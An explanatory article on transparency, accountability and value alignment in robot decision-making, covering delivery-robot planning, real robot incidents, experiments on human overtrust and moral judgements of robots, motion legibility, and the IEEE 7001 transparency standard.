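# Transparency, accountability and value alignment in robot decision algorithms

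## What the three requirements mean and why robots raise them

A robot decision algorithm is the software that turns a robot's sensor data into a choice of physical action. The earliest industrial robots barely had one. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a first generation, from the 1950s to the 1970s, that repeated fixed motions with no sensory feedback. Robots then gained cameras and touch sensors and used if-then rules to react to what they detected. Since the 2010s they have increasingly planned their own movements and learned from experience, so a robot can now do things that nobody specifically programmed.

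Older machines mostly worked away from people or could do little damage. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) observed in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that neither restriction holds for driverless vehicles. The same is true of the robots that now deliver meals along city pavements. Lawmakers, researchers and the public ask the makers of such machines to meet three ethical requirements. Transparency means that people can find out what a robot is doing and why. Accountability means that identifiable people answer for what it does. Value alignment means that its goals and behaviour fit human values, and a more demanding definition adds that the people affected must have helped choose those values. Each term has competing definitions, and the differences start to matter once a robot has hurt someone.

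### How a robot decides

A delivery robot, a knee-high box on wheels, is moving along a crowded pavement, and a man with a pushchair has stopped ahead of it. Many times a second, the robot's software repeats roughly the same steps. It senses its surroundings through camera images and gets a rough location from satellite positioning. It classifies parts of the image with labels such as "adult", "pushchair" or "kerb". It predicts where each of those things will be a few seconds later, plans a path, and acts by turning the path into wheel speeds. Yang and colleagues point out that an error at an early stage alters the inputs on which later stages depend. If the software labels the pushchair a litter bin, it will predict that the pushchair stays put, and a planner with no fault in it may steer the robot straight into the pushchair's way.

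Many of the ethical questions arise in the planning step, which engineers build in different ways. The oldest approach is to write rules, such as "if a person comes within one metre, stop". Charisi and colleagues see advantages in this, since designers settle the principles in advance and can verify the system against them before anyone encounters it. But someone has to turn continuous sensor values into a yes or no for "person" and "within one metre", and each term then keeps one fixed meaning even when the context changes. Rules work best where designers can foresee the situations. On a busy pavement, somebody is nearly always within a metre, so a meal delivery robot with this rule would be stopped most of the time.

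Another way is to give the planner a cost function, a formula that scores each possible action, and have it take the action with the lowest score. Suppose the score is the delay in seconds plus a penalty *w* for each person the robot passes at less than a metre. Squeezing between the two walkers takes 2 seconds and involves two close passes, so it scores 2 + 2*w*. Waiting for them to go by takes 8 seconds, so it scores 8. If *w* is 1, squeezing through scores 4 and the robot does it. If *w* is 5, it scores 12 and the robot waits. Whoever sets *w* decides how much delay the robot will accept to avoid passing someone too closely.

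In practice, engineers may choose such numbers for other reasons. The simulated robot in *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025) moves by a social force model, a formula in which the destination pulls the robot forward while people and obstacles push it away. Delivery robots had no established settings for this model, so the researchers tried 81 combinations on a straight pavement with two fixed obstacles. They compared turning behaviour, smoothness, travel time and distance, and kept one combination as the default. None of these measures covers how the manoeuvre feels to someone coming the other way.

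A learned model has no such formula to inspect. *From Imitation to Alignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowPilot, a model built for this job. It takes 11 consecutive frames from a single camera and a satellite-positioning goal, and produces a path for the next four seconds without a map. It was trained partly on 300 hours of recordings of people remotely steering 281 pavement robots. The model refines random noise into several candidate paths built around typical manoeuvres, then ranks them. The basic version succeeded on 42 per cent of its runs in simulation. Its parameters presumably contain a trade-off between delay and personal space, but nobody can read *w* off them.

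### The ethical concerns

The UK-RAS Network's white paper *Ethical Issues for Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2019) lists the main worries, and most of them apply to a delivery robot on the pavement. One is opacity. If nobody can scrutinise a decision, it may be unfair and nobody can correct it. Another is bias. A vehicle whose training images under-represent an ethnic group may fail to recognise members of that group as human, which puts them at greater risk. The white paper also warns that vulnerable users may become attached to or dependent on robots that appear to have feelings. A delivery robot with painted-on eyes raises a milder version of this worry, because the eyes suggest that it has noticed you, whether or not its camera has detected you.

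People can lose control of a robot even when it has a stop button. The white paper considers ships' captains who would supervise several vessels at once from a centre on shore, and applies a principle it attributes to Kant, "ought implies can". It makes no sense to require people to take over if they can't do so in the time they have. The same would apply to an office worker who watches a dozen delivery robots on a screen.

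Accountability concerns who answers for the result of a robot's decision. *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures* (Dignum et al.) asks who is liable when an autonomous car harms a pedestrian: the builder of the sensors, the builder of the software, the authorities that allowed the car on the road, or the owner who adjusted its settings. If none of them had enough knowledge or control to deserve the blame, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

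Software that only produces text or scores raises versions of all these problems. But a bank can reopen a loan application that its software wrongly refused, whereas a collision cannot be undone. A robot that plans four seconds ahead also leaves no time for anyone to review its decisions. And the people at risk may have no dealings with the company behind the robot. According to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), a parking attendant has sued the delivery-robot company Starship Technologies, alleging that one of its robots knocked her to the ground in a university garage in the autumn of 2023. *Delivery robot disaster* (Weiss, 2026) reports her claim that the robot backed into her unexpectedly and caused "severe and permanent injuries". Yang and colleagues conclude that transparency and accountability carry over from ordinary AI but need to be adapted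 for robots. Transparency has to cover decisions that depend on real-time sensor readings, and accountability has to settle liability for physical injury and property damage.

### Transparency and accountability

Transparency is how much a given person can find out about what a robot is doing, why, and what it can and cannot do. Explainability is the part of transparency that concerns understandable reasons for a particular decision. A survey of AI ethics guidelines, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), found transparency in 73 of 84 documents, more than any other principle, but the documents interpreted their principles differently.

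The information a robot needs to provide depends on who the "given person" is. Charisi and colleagues want a robot's ethical workings to be open to designers, users and regulators, each to the extent and in the manner they need. The IEEE 7001 standard defines levels of transparency for different audiences. An engineer may want the camera frames and the ranked paths, while the man with the pushchair wants to know whether the robot is going left or right.

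Accountability is an arrangement in which identifiable people or organisations must explain a robot's conduct to others and bear the consequences. The ART principles (accountability, responsibility and transparency), which Dignum and colleagues apply to social robots, separate accountability from responsibility. The paper's abstract gives "autonomy" for the A, but its text and diagram give "accountability". In ART, accountability is the need to explain and justify decisions to users and others with whom the system interacts. Responsibility is a chain that links the robot's decision to developers, manufacturers, users and policy-makers. The robot is an artefact and never bears moral or legal responsibility; designers can at most require it to detect its errors and call for a human. Transparency is the ability to describe, inspect and reproduce how the system decides and learns, including where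 its data came from.

Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, reviewed the literature of several disciplines and found little agreement on what accountability means. One review they cite counted 113 conceptions of it in 217 articles about non-governmental organisations alone. Most conceptions describe a relationship in which one party owes an account and another is entitled to demand it. The process starts with information, moves on to a debate in which the second party can question the first, and ends in a judgment. This may lead to a sanction, compensation, correction of the failure, or a guarantee that it will not happen again.

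Suppose the delivery robot hits the pushchair and its software then produces a flawless explanation, down to the moment when it mistook the pushchair for a bin. By the ART definition, that explanation provides most of what accountability requires. By the relational definition, the process has only begun, because the father still needs somebody to question and an authority that can make the company pay or take the robot off the street. The relational definition is better for robots, since the prospect of consequences gives the company a reason to fix the classifier. Dignum and colleagues place liability under responsibility, but *Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019), a study of industrial projects that starts from the ART principles, treats responsibility as primarily internal. On that reading, the duty to bear consequences can be left out of both accountability and responsibility.

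Cranefield and Oren also want software agents to give and demand accounts themselves. This can be consistent with the position of Dignum and colleagues, despite the apparent contradiction, if the robot supplies the account and people bear the consequences.

Definitions of transparency differ too. Dignum and colleagues accept auditing and certification in place of understanding, just as drivers trust a certified engine without knowing how combustion works. Farooq and Iqbal (2025), in *Towards Transparent Ethical AI*, ask for more: inspectable algorithms, disclosed ethical principles, a clear statement of the robot's purpose and limits, and real-time analysis of its decisions. They admit that a robot may struggle to explain split-second choices without slowing down. A certificate might satisfy the city council, but only something closer to real-time analysis would help the man with the pushchair.

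Accountability depends on transparency because nobody can establish why a system malfunctioned or who is responsible without understanding how it works, as *AI Ethics in Industry* (2019) notes in setting out the ART model. That understanding may stay inside the company, however. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) separates transparency for internal control from transparency as a right of the public, and a firm that keeps perfect logs but does not disclose them has only the first kind.

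### Value alignment, and what "participatory" adds

Dignum and colleagues divide alignment into two steps. Designers first identify the values the robot should uphold, then decide how to rank them and what the robot should do when every available action violates at least one. In the cost function above, the number *w* sets the ranking. A learned model has to learn it from examples. In work by He and colleagues, an operator watched the paths that FlowPilot predicted on real pavements and took over whenever one looked unsafe or socially inappropriate. Each takeover pairs the operator's correction with the robot's rejected choice. Further training then makes the corrected type of manoeuvre more probable relative to the rejected type. Part of this training reduces the penalty −log σ(βΔ), where Δ is the log-probability of the corrected type minus that of the rejected type, β is a positive constant,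 and σ maps any number to the range between 0 and 1. The penalty shrinks as Δ grows.

These are human preferences, but they are the operator's. In participatory value alignment, the affected people help choose the values or rules through voting, consultation or shared design. They might set *w* or help write a robot constitution, which is a list of behavioural rules in ordinary language for the AI model that directs a robot. Pedestrians may well choose a higher *w* than a company that promises hot food. The UK-RAS Network expects that involving genuine end-users will reduce bias and reveal effects on privacy and safety, but doubts that it will help much with opacity. For a delivery robot, "end-users" is too narrow a group, since it suggests the customers and leaves out the people the robot passes.

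Dignum and colleagues state that participation leads to socially accepted results, which may still be morally unacceptable. For example, a neighbourhood could vote for robots that give way to everyone except people sleeping rough. They offer a deliberation procedure, MOOD, in which participants name the values that each option promotes or demotes, give their reasons, then rank the options again and discuss what has changed. This should improve the thinking behind a vote, but a majority can still choose badly after careful thought.

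### Fairness, predictability and controllability

People who share a pavement with a robot also expect it to be fair, predictable and controllable, whatever its makers have documented. Fairness means that the robot does not treat some people worse than others, or put more risk on them, without a good reason. The UK-RAS Network describes this as distributive justice, extended from goods to risks, and says the distribution has to be rational and defensible. Predictability means that people nearby can anticipate what the robot will do. Controllability means that a person can correct it, stop it or take over in time to make a difference.

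A robot's behaviour can be hard to predict even when its choices can be traced afterwards. FlowPilot's candidate paths begin as random noise, so it may produce different paths for the same scene. With a complete log, engineers could replay the choice later, but that would not help a pedestrian predict whether the robot will go left or right. He and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this family can introduce excessive randomness, and they designed the typical manoeuvres partly to curb it. Conversely, a robot that stops whenever anyone comes near is easy to predict, even for people who cannot find out why it stops.

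In late summer 2026, a cluster of delivery robots blocked a pavement in Chicago. Their operator, Coco, said a deployment error had made several of them reroute at once, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), which describes no injuries. A more serious incident happened in Tallinn at about six in the evening on 26 October 2026, when a Starship robot drove onto a pedestrian crossing against a red light. A bus driver braked hard, the bus and the robot collided, and standing passengers fell. The city's transport company said up to nine people were injured, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents.

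Starship said the robot had misread the traffic light because of the lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. Its chief operating officer added that a light sensor had not worked properly, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026). This explanation was specific enough to act on, and the company rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated. But it did not help the bus driver. The transport company said that the driver and other road users had noticed the robot approaching, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). They had no way of knowing that it would not stop.

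Humans took control after the crash, when Starship's support team had the robot moved off the road. The transport company alleged that the robot had left the scene before the police came. Starship replied that its telemetry showed the robot waiting in a safe spot beside the road for several minutes. Both the telemetry and the explanation of the red light came from Starship, whose robot caused the crash. A board member of the transport company said it was up to the police to establish what had happened.

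## Experiments on what people expect of robots

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had people follow a robot to a conference room, then staged a fire to see whether they would follow it again. All 26 participants did, although half had watched the same robot navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment whose volunteers, mostly college students, thought they had come to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. A brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and steered by a hidden researcher, led them to the room. In the version where the robot guided them badly, it took them into the wrong room and circled twice before it reached the right one. Once they were inside with the door shut, artificial smoke filled the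 hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the robot lit up in red, its white arms pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in through.

Other accounts give different totals. According to Engadget's *humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016), two more people never left the room and the researchers removed another two from the study. In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette counts 42 participants, of whom 37 followed the robot, 3 left by the marked exit and 2 waited beside the robot. This larger total includes extra trials in which the robot looked even less dependable. An experimenter told some volunteers that it had broken down, and during the emergency others saw it point towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Subtracting the original 26 participants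 leaves 16 in the extra trials, 11 of whom still followed the robot.

### Trust that exceeds reliability

Nobody refused to follow the robot, including the 13 people who had seen it get lost and the 13 who had not. If trust (how far people are willing to depend on a robot) tracked reliability (how often it gets things right), the first group should have followed it less often. With only 13 people in that group, though, seeing no refusals is still compatible (at 95 per cent confidence) with a true refusal rate of about one in five.

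Following the robot may not have been a mistake, either. There was smoke in the hallway the participants knew, and students in a university study may have assumed that nobody would lead them into danger. The dark-room trials are better evidence of overtrust because the robot's advice was visibly bad, but very few people took part in them.

The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. Engadget reports that some participants told the researchers they had followed it because of the sign on its side. But in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes.

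In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm during an experiment with 112 unsuspecting people. About 95 per cent followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit, which supports the finding that people readily follow robots in an alarm. The experiment compared individuals with groups, and two approaches to designing the robots, but it did not compare good guides with bad ones. It therefore provides little evidence about whether a robot's earlier errors would have deterred people from following it.

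In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) made a robot's advice random, so it carried no information about the right answer. In their first experiment, 135 people played a drone operator. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot presented itself as fallible and stressed that the decision was the participant's.

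People reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent. They kept some judgement of their own, giving way more often when their first answer had been wrong and when they were less sure of it. Had they given way equally often whether they were right or wrong, accuracy would have dropped to about 46 per cent. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen.

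Robinette proposed that robots should tell people when not to trust them. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that this would work. It examined a family healthcare robot whose information contradicted a person's memory. Whether the robot communicated with low or high transparency, participants tended to side with it, and most often explained the discrepancy by supposing that the person had misremembered or overlooked something. If the robot is wrong about whether someone has taken a pill, an explanation that makes it sound better informed could do harm.

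### Sacrificing one person to save several

People also have expectations about what a robot ought to choose. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) reported the first comparison of moral judgements about human and robot agents. In two online experiments with 316 participants in total, people considered a version of the trolley problem in which either a human or a robot can divert a runaway vehicle so that it kills one person instead of four. They judged whether the sacrifice was permissible, whether the agent's choice was wrong, and how much blame the agent deserved.

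Participants expected the robot to make the sacrifice more strongly than they expected it of the human. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023), which reviews this line of work, adds that far fewer people called the sacrifice wrong when a robot made it. People blamed a human considerably more for acting than for doing nothing, but they blamed a robot almost as much for doing nothing as for acting.

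One explanation is that people judge machines by outcomes and humans by intentions. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) takes this conclusion from an earlier set of more than 80 randomised experiments. On this account, a man who stands by while four people die can say in his defence that he could not bring himself to kill. A robot has no such reluctance, and people judge it by the number of deaths.

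Later results are mixed. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found that people in both the United States and Japan assigned greater blame to robots that fail to intervene, though the two countries differed somewhat in the norms they applied to robots. Two of the three authors had also worked on the 2015 paper, so this was not an independent replication. An earlier study led by Komatsu found that neither the kind of agent nor its choice affected judgements of wrongness, according to the review in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*. In that paper's own experiments, with 626 participants, people in the trolley case blamed an AI more than a human regardless of what it did.

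Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that people blamed agents who broke a norm more than agents who followed it, by the same margin for humans and machines. This need not contradict Malle and colleagues. People could blame humans and robots equally for breaking norms and still hold robots to a separate norm, such as "save the greater number". The dispute is then over whether such a norm exists and which situations it covers. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023) notes that in several studies of road accidents, people wanted human drivers and self-driving cars to make similar choices. That counts against extending the trolley result to traffic.

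The trolley result may not extend to daily life either. *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions* (2018) compared companion robots that followed different ethical theories. The utilitarian robot, which calculates the option with the best overall outcome, attracted the most blame across several dilemmas, most clearly in everyday ones. This should concern makers more than the trolley result, since a delivery robot will have many ordinary conflicts with pedestrians before it has to choose between lives. A planner that minimises a cost function resembles the utilitarian robot, as it may push past one person to save several customers a wait. The paper instead recommends procedures based on rules or values for companion robots.

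Blame also matters for accountability, because people can blame a robot without anything changing. *Descriptive AI Ethics* (Lima and Cha, 2021) summarises research in which people blamed automated systems, though less than humans, and wanted to punish them while knowing that punishment would not work. Meier and colleagues found in their third study that the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whether the agent was human or machine. If the same happens after a real accident, people who blame the robot could put less blame on the company that set its penalties. Lima and Cha warn that designers may use their systems as liability shields. Accountability therefore cannot simply follow the public's first instinct about whom to blame.

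### Predictable and legible motion

In most encounters with robots, people face no moral dilemma and only need to know where the robot is going. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that this involves two separate properties. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, which depends on P(motion | goal), the probability of the motion given the goal. Motion is legible if it reveals the goal to an observer who does not know it yet, which depends on P(goal | motion so far).

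Suppose two cups are close together on a table, and a robot's hand is going to pick up the one on the right. The direct paths to the two cups are nearly the same at first. The hand could also swing out to one side before reaching for the cup. The invented numbers below show how likely an observer would consider each opening movement, and what the observer should conclude from it if both cups are equally likely targets beforehand.

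| Opening movement | Probability if the goal is the right cup | Probability if the goal is the left cup | Resulting probability that the goal is the right cup |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Straight ahead | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Swing to the right | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Swing to the left | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The last column is calculated with Bayes' rule. For the swing to the right, it is (0.18 × 0.5) / (0.18 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5) = 0.90. The straight movement is more predictable than the swing, at 0.80 against 0.18, but the observer can't tell from it which cup the robot is reaching for, whereas the swing shows this early.

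Dragan and colleagues modelled such probabilities instead of asking people to supply them. They assumed that an observer expects efficient movement, so a path's probability falls exponentially as its cost, such as its length, rises. Their legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part, when the information is most useful. A robot can raise this score by exaggerating its movement, but if the hand swings too far out, the observer will wonder whether it is reaching for either cup.

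Legibility matters more to the man with the pushchair because he does not know the robot's path along the pavement. A robot that drifts to its left from ten metres away shows him which side it will take. One that comes straight at him and swerves at the last moment may have followed the shorter path, and an engineer who knew its goal might have predicted that path exactly. If a robot always slowed early and obviously before stopping, road users at a crossing like the one in Tallinn could tell when it was not going to stop.

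A robot's mistakes can be predictable, just as its movements can. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six tangram puzzles with a robot arm, which they made fail in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. The arm either froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where the parallelogram belonged, or failed to close its gripper and carried on as if it had the piece. Some participants saw the same failure three times, while others saw all three kinds.

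Ratings of the robot's intelligence fell more when its failures differed than when the same failure recurred, particularly at the second failure. A partner who sees the gripper fail twice can watch the gripper, but cannot prepare for a new fault each time. None of the faults in this experiment could hurt anybody, but a consistent fault can still be dangerous. For example, if a delivery robot misread every red light in the same way, only people who had seen it happen could predict it.

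The experiment also varied what the robot did after a failure. In one version it carried on as if nothing had happened. In another it apologised and said that something might have gone wrong, without identifying the problem. In a third it named the fault and, except after freezing, tried to correct it. Participants rated both kinds of acknowledgement above silence, especially for the grasping and planning failures. It is slightly worrying that the vague apology helped, because it gave participants almost no information about what to expect next. Makers who judge transparency by ratings could end up with a robot that apologises without explaining what went wrong.

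### What people say they want, and what they do

Researchers also use surveys to ask about these expectations directly. *AI-Ethics by Design* (Kieslich, Keller and Starke, 2021) analyses answers from 1,099 people in Germany about seven principles: explainability, fairness, security, accountability, accuracy, privacy and limits on machine autonomy. In this conjoint survey, respondents rated complete designs that satisfied some principles better than others, and the researchers then worked out how much each principle contributed to the ratings. This is more informative than asking whether fairness matters, since nearly everyone will say yes.

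On average, the seven principles mattered about equally to respondents. This result doesn't support sacrificing fairness for explainability, or human control for accuracy, on the grounds that the public cares less about one of them. But groups of respondents had quite different priorities. If half of a population cared only about fairness and the other half only about security, the two would be equally important on average, and a compromise might please nobody. The researchers also excluded 104 respondents who rated every design the same, so the analysis leaves out people who may have had no preference.

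The survey was about a system that detects tax fraud, so its results may not hold for robots. A pedestrian, for example, may find a way to stop a robot more useful than an explanation afterwards. Even for software, the ranking depends on context. In research that Kieslich and colleagues review, fairness had the largest effect on people's satisfaction with algorithms, while transparency best predicted their trust.

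People tend to oppose machines making moral decisions at all. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, found this in studies of driving, law, medicine and war, and attributed it partly to the belief that machines lack a complete mind. Participants in a field study of military advisers, *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), gave similar reasons. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody who received the robot's advice mentioned following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons.

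These statements seem inconsistent with the behaviour that Holbrook and colleagues recorded. Their participants, who were also deciding about life and death, reversed their decision on whether to fire in 61.9 per cent of cases where the robot disputed their identification of the target. The two studies used different people and tasks, so they don't prove that anyone said one thing and did another. The drone task was also deliberately confusing, and uncertain people have more reason to take advice. Still, people who defer to a robot can usually find a reason afterwards, and an interview would record that reason even if it didn't influence their decision.

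Participants who switched to the robot's answer were no more confident in it than they had been in their own, at about 48 per cent compared with about 49 per cent. They formally had the human control that people ask for, since the robot could neither change an answer nor launch a missile. Yet when it objected, which it did at random, participants usually changed their answer.

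## IEEE 7001: a standard that measures robot transparency

IEEE 7001 is a technical standard for measuring how much people can find out about a robot or other autonomous system. It comes from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional body that also produced the Wi-Fi standard. IEEE authorised the project in December 2016 under the draft name P7001. It approved the standard in December 2021 and published it in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). According to IEEE, the general principle is that people should always be able to understand why and how a system behaved as it did.

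A few months before the approval, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explained their draft of the standard in *IEEE P7001* and gave a shortened version of its levels for robots. They define transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a particular person. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form meaningful to that person.

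The standard has a separate scale for each of five groups, because what informs an engineer may mean nothing to the robot's owner. Users need to predict what the robot will do. Bystanders need to know that they are dealing with a machine and what it records about them. Safety certifiers want evidence of how the maker tested the robot, and accident investigators want a record of what happened. Lawyers and expert witnesses have to interpret the other experts' findings, and may also want to know how well the company was run.

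### What a robot must provide at each level

Each scale runs from 0 to 5. Level 1 is roughly what a well-designed robot already offers or could easily add, while some higher levels needed further research when the drafters wrote them. An assessor checks whether the robot demonstrably has the required feature. Winfield and colleagues give the levels for two groups in full.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
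|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recorder that lets them replay the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation in place of the plain manual | A log, with times, of sensor readings, users' commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | A spoken or written answer to "why did you just do that?" | The same log in an existing open or industry format, with the robot's high-level decisions |
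| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

A robot at level 4 for investigators must also meet levels 1 to 3, but the levels for users are not cumulative, so a maker can offer the visualisation without the manual.

In the Tallinn crash, a level 2 log would contain the camera images and show that the wheels kept turning. Level 3 would add the decision to cross, and level 4 would add that the robot had classified the light as green. Level 4 is the hardest to achieve. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* says that recorders in driverless cars had shown investigators what went wrong but not why. Level 3 was also difficult in 2021 because robots in general had no standard log format, though a proposed robot data recorder could provide one.

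The drafters' two imaginary products, a robot teddy bear and a vacuum cleaner for hospitals, illustrate the levels for the other groups. A robot reaches level 1 for bystanders by identifying itself as a machine, and level 2 by showing where its sensors are and publishing what data it stores. Certifiers get a description of the system and its testing at level 2 and a simulation at level 3. Higher levels may give them access to the source code and training data. For lawyers, the levels require, in order, certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, an ethical governance process, and complete audit trails for all of these.

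### A home care robot, assessed and specified

Winfield and colleagues mention a care robot to illustrate what users need, but they do not score one. A hypothetical example is a wheeled robot in the flat of an 82-year-old woman. It reminds her to take her tablets, fetches things, and phones her daughter if she falls. The reminders follow written rules, while a learned model decides from camera images whether she has fallen.

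The maker supplies a printed manual, and the robot announces that it is a robot when it starts up. The robot stores timestamped camera images, other sensor readings, commands and motor outputs in the maker's own format. It is certified under ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, and the maker will show certifiers how it tested the machine. The maker's quality management is certified, but it has never carried out an ethical risk assessment.

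| Group | Score now | What keeps it from scoring higher | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 | It cannot answer questions about its actions | 1, 3 and 4 |
| Bystanders, such as a visiting nurse | 1 | Nobody tells them where the cameras are or what the maker keeps | 2 |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | They have no simulation to test | At least 3 |
| Accident investigators | 2 | The log has a private format and omits decisions | 4 |
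| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 1 | The company has no ethical risk assessment | 4 |

The targets should be based on what could go wrong. Winfield and colleagues recommend an ethical risk assessment using the British standard BS 8611. For this robot, the obvious dangers are a second dose of tablets and a fall that it fails to report. The woman cannot consult a manual while lying on the floor after a fall, so she should be able to ask the robot beforehand, "What would you do if I fell down?" She should also be able to ask why it has just told her to take a tablet. Level 2 would be pleasant for the daughter but is not essential.

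If the robot fails to phone, investigators need to know whether the camera missed the woman, the model classified her as napping, or the call did not go through. A log of the robot's reasons could distinguish these cases. The drafters let the hospital vacuum cleaner stop at level 3 because it has few behaviours and does not learn, but neither reason applies to this robot.

Certifiers need the simulation because they cannot ask an 82-year-old to fall repeatedly. They should also see the fall detector's training data, even though that belongs to the higher levels. If the detector keeps learning in the flat, the certificate becomes doubtful, because current verification methods assume that a system's behaviour will not change, as Winfield and Jirotka (2018) point out in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*. The target for lawyers is the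 one the drafters set for the vacuum cleaner, since it would be hard to justify asking for less from a robot that handles medicines.

### Do people understand a robot better when they can see its decisions?

The standard is based on the assumption that the required features help people. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, had tested one such feature on untrained observers. They used R5, a small tracked robot that roamed a pen looking for humans. Its plan contained six "drives" in order of priority, including avoiding obstacles, checking whether a source of heat was a person, and sleeping to save the battery. A live display showed the plan as a diagram and highlighted the active parts.

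In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video online, 23 with the display and 22 without it. In the second, 55 adults watched the robot in person at a science centre in Bristol, 27 with the display on and 28 with it off. Participants then explained in their own words what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and what the researcher in the pen was doing. A researcher scored each answer 0, 1 or 2, and in the online experiment did not know who had seen the display.

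On the resulting scale of 0 to 6, the average score rose from 1.86 to 3.39 online and from 1.89 to 3.52 at the science centre. These increases are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0065 and p = 0.0013). Still, people who saw the display averaged less than 60 per cent of the marks. Some observers with science or engineering degrees believed that the robot was mapping the room or looking for certain colours, and one wondered whether it was about to throw something into a bucket.

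People were also poor judges of their own understanding. Among those who watched the video without the display, 68 per cent said they understood the robot's objective, although their average score was under 2. With the display the figure was 74 per cent, which is not a significant difference, even though viewers' actual understanding was much better. This is a reason to be cautious about research that relies on ratings. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) presents a questionnaire on how transparent people *perceive* a robot to be. It could complement an assessment under IEEE 7001, but owners might still misunderstand a robot that does well on both.

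One weakness of the Bristol experiment is that the researchers switched the display on and off for periods of the day instead of assigning people at random. Neither experiment tested whether observers could predict the robot's next move. Theodorou and Wortham later helped to draft the standard, but its abbreviated levels for users do not include a live display. Sound may work as well as a screen. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot speak its decisions aloud, and in initial experiments they found an improvement comparable with that from the display.

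Newer studies mostly report what people think of an explanation. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compared three explanation styles, and participants rated the one that balanced detail with clarity highest for trust and satisfaction. The evidence for individual qualities is weak. After correction for multiple comparisons, that style's advantage over one of the other styles remained significant for completeness (p = 0.046) but not for sufficient detail (p = 0.058) or for how dependable the robot seemed (p = 0.134).

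In an online study with 20 people, *HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) explained how a robot in a group conversation chose whom to address and what kind of remark to make. Participants found explanations that broke the choice into stages more helpful.

An explanation can also repair trust. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot gave a reason, but recovered better over time when the robot gave one. A care robot that refuses to fetch a second dose should probably explain itself, even if the woman is annoyed at first. However, explanations do not reliably improve understanding or decisions. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) reviews research in which they did not, and other work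 in which offering several levels of explanation helped.

### A high score does not make a robot safe or fair

A robot that often knocks people over could still come with an excellent manual, a complete log and a tool for replaying each collision. A company gets credit on the lawyers' scale for assessing the ethical risks, whatever the assessment found. A fall detector that works badly for some groups of people could reach the same transparency levels as one that works equally well for everybody.

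The minimum for compliance is also very low. A robot complies if it reaches level 1 for one group, so a printed manual is enough. Winfield and colleagues concede that a bare statement of compliance would be misleading, and they want makers to report the result for every group. They add that a dangerous robot needs higher levels than a harmless one. This is a reasonable defence of the standard as a measure of transparency, but the scores are evidence only of how easily others can discover a robot's faults, so a buyer needs other evidence of how many faults it has.

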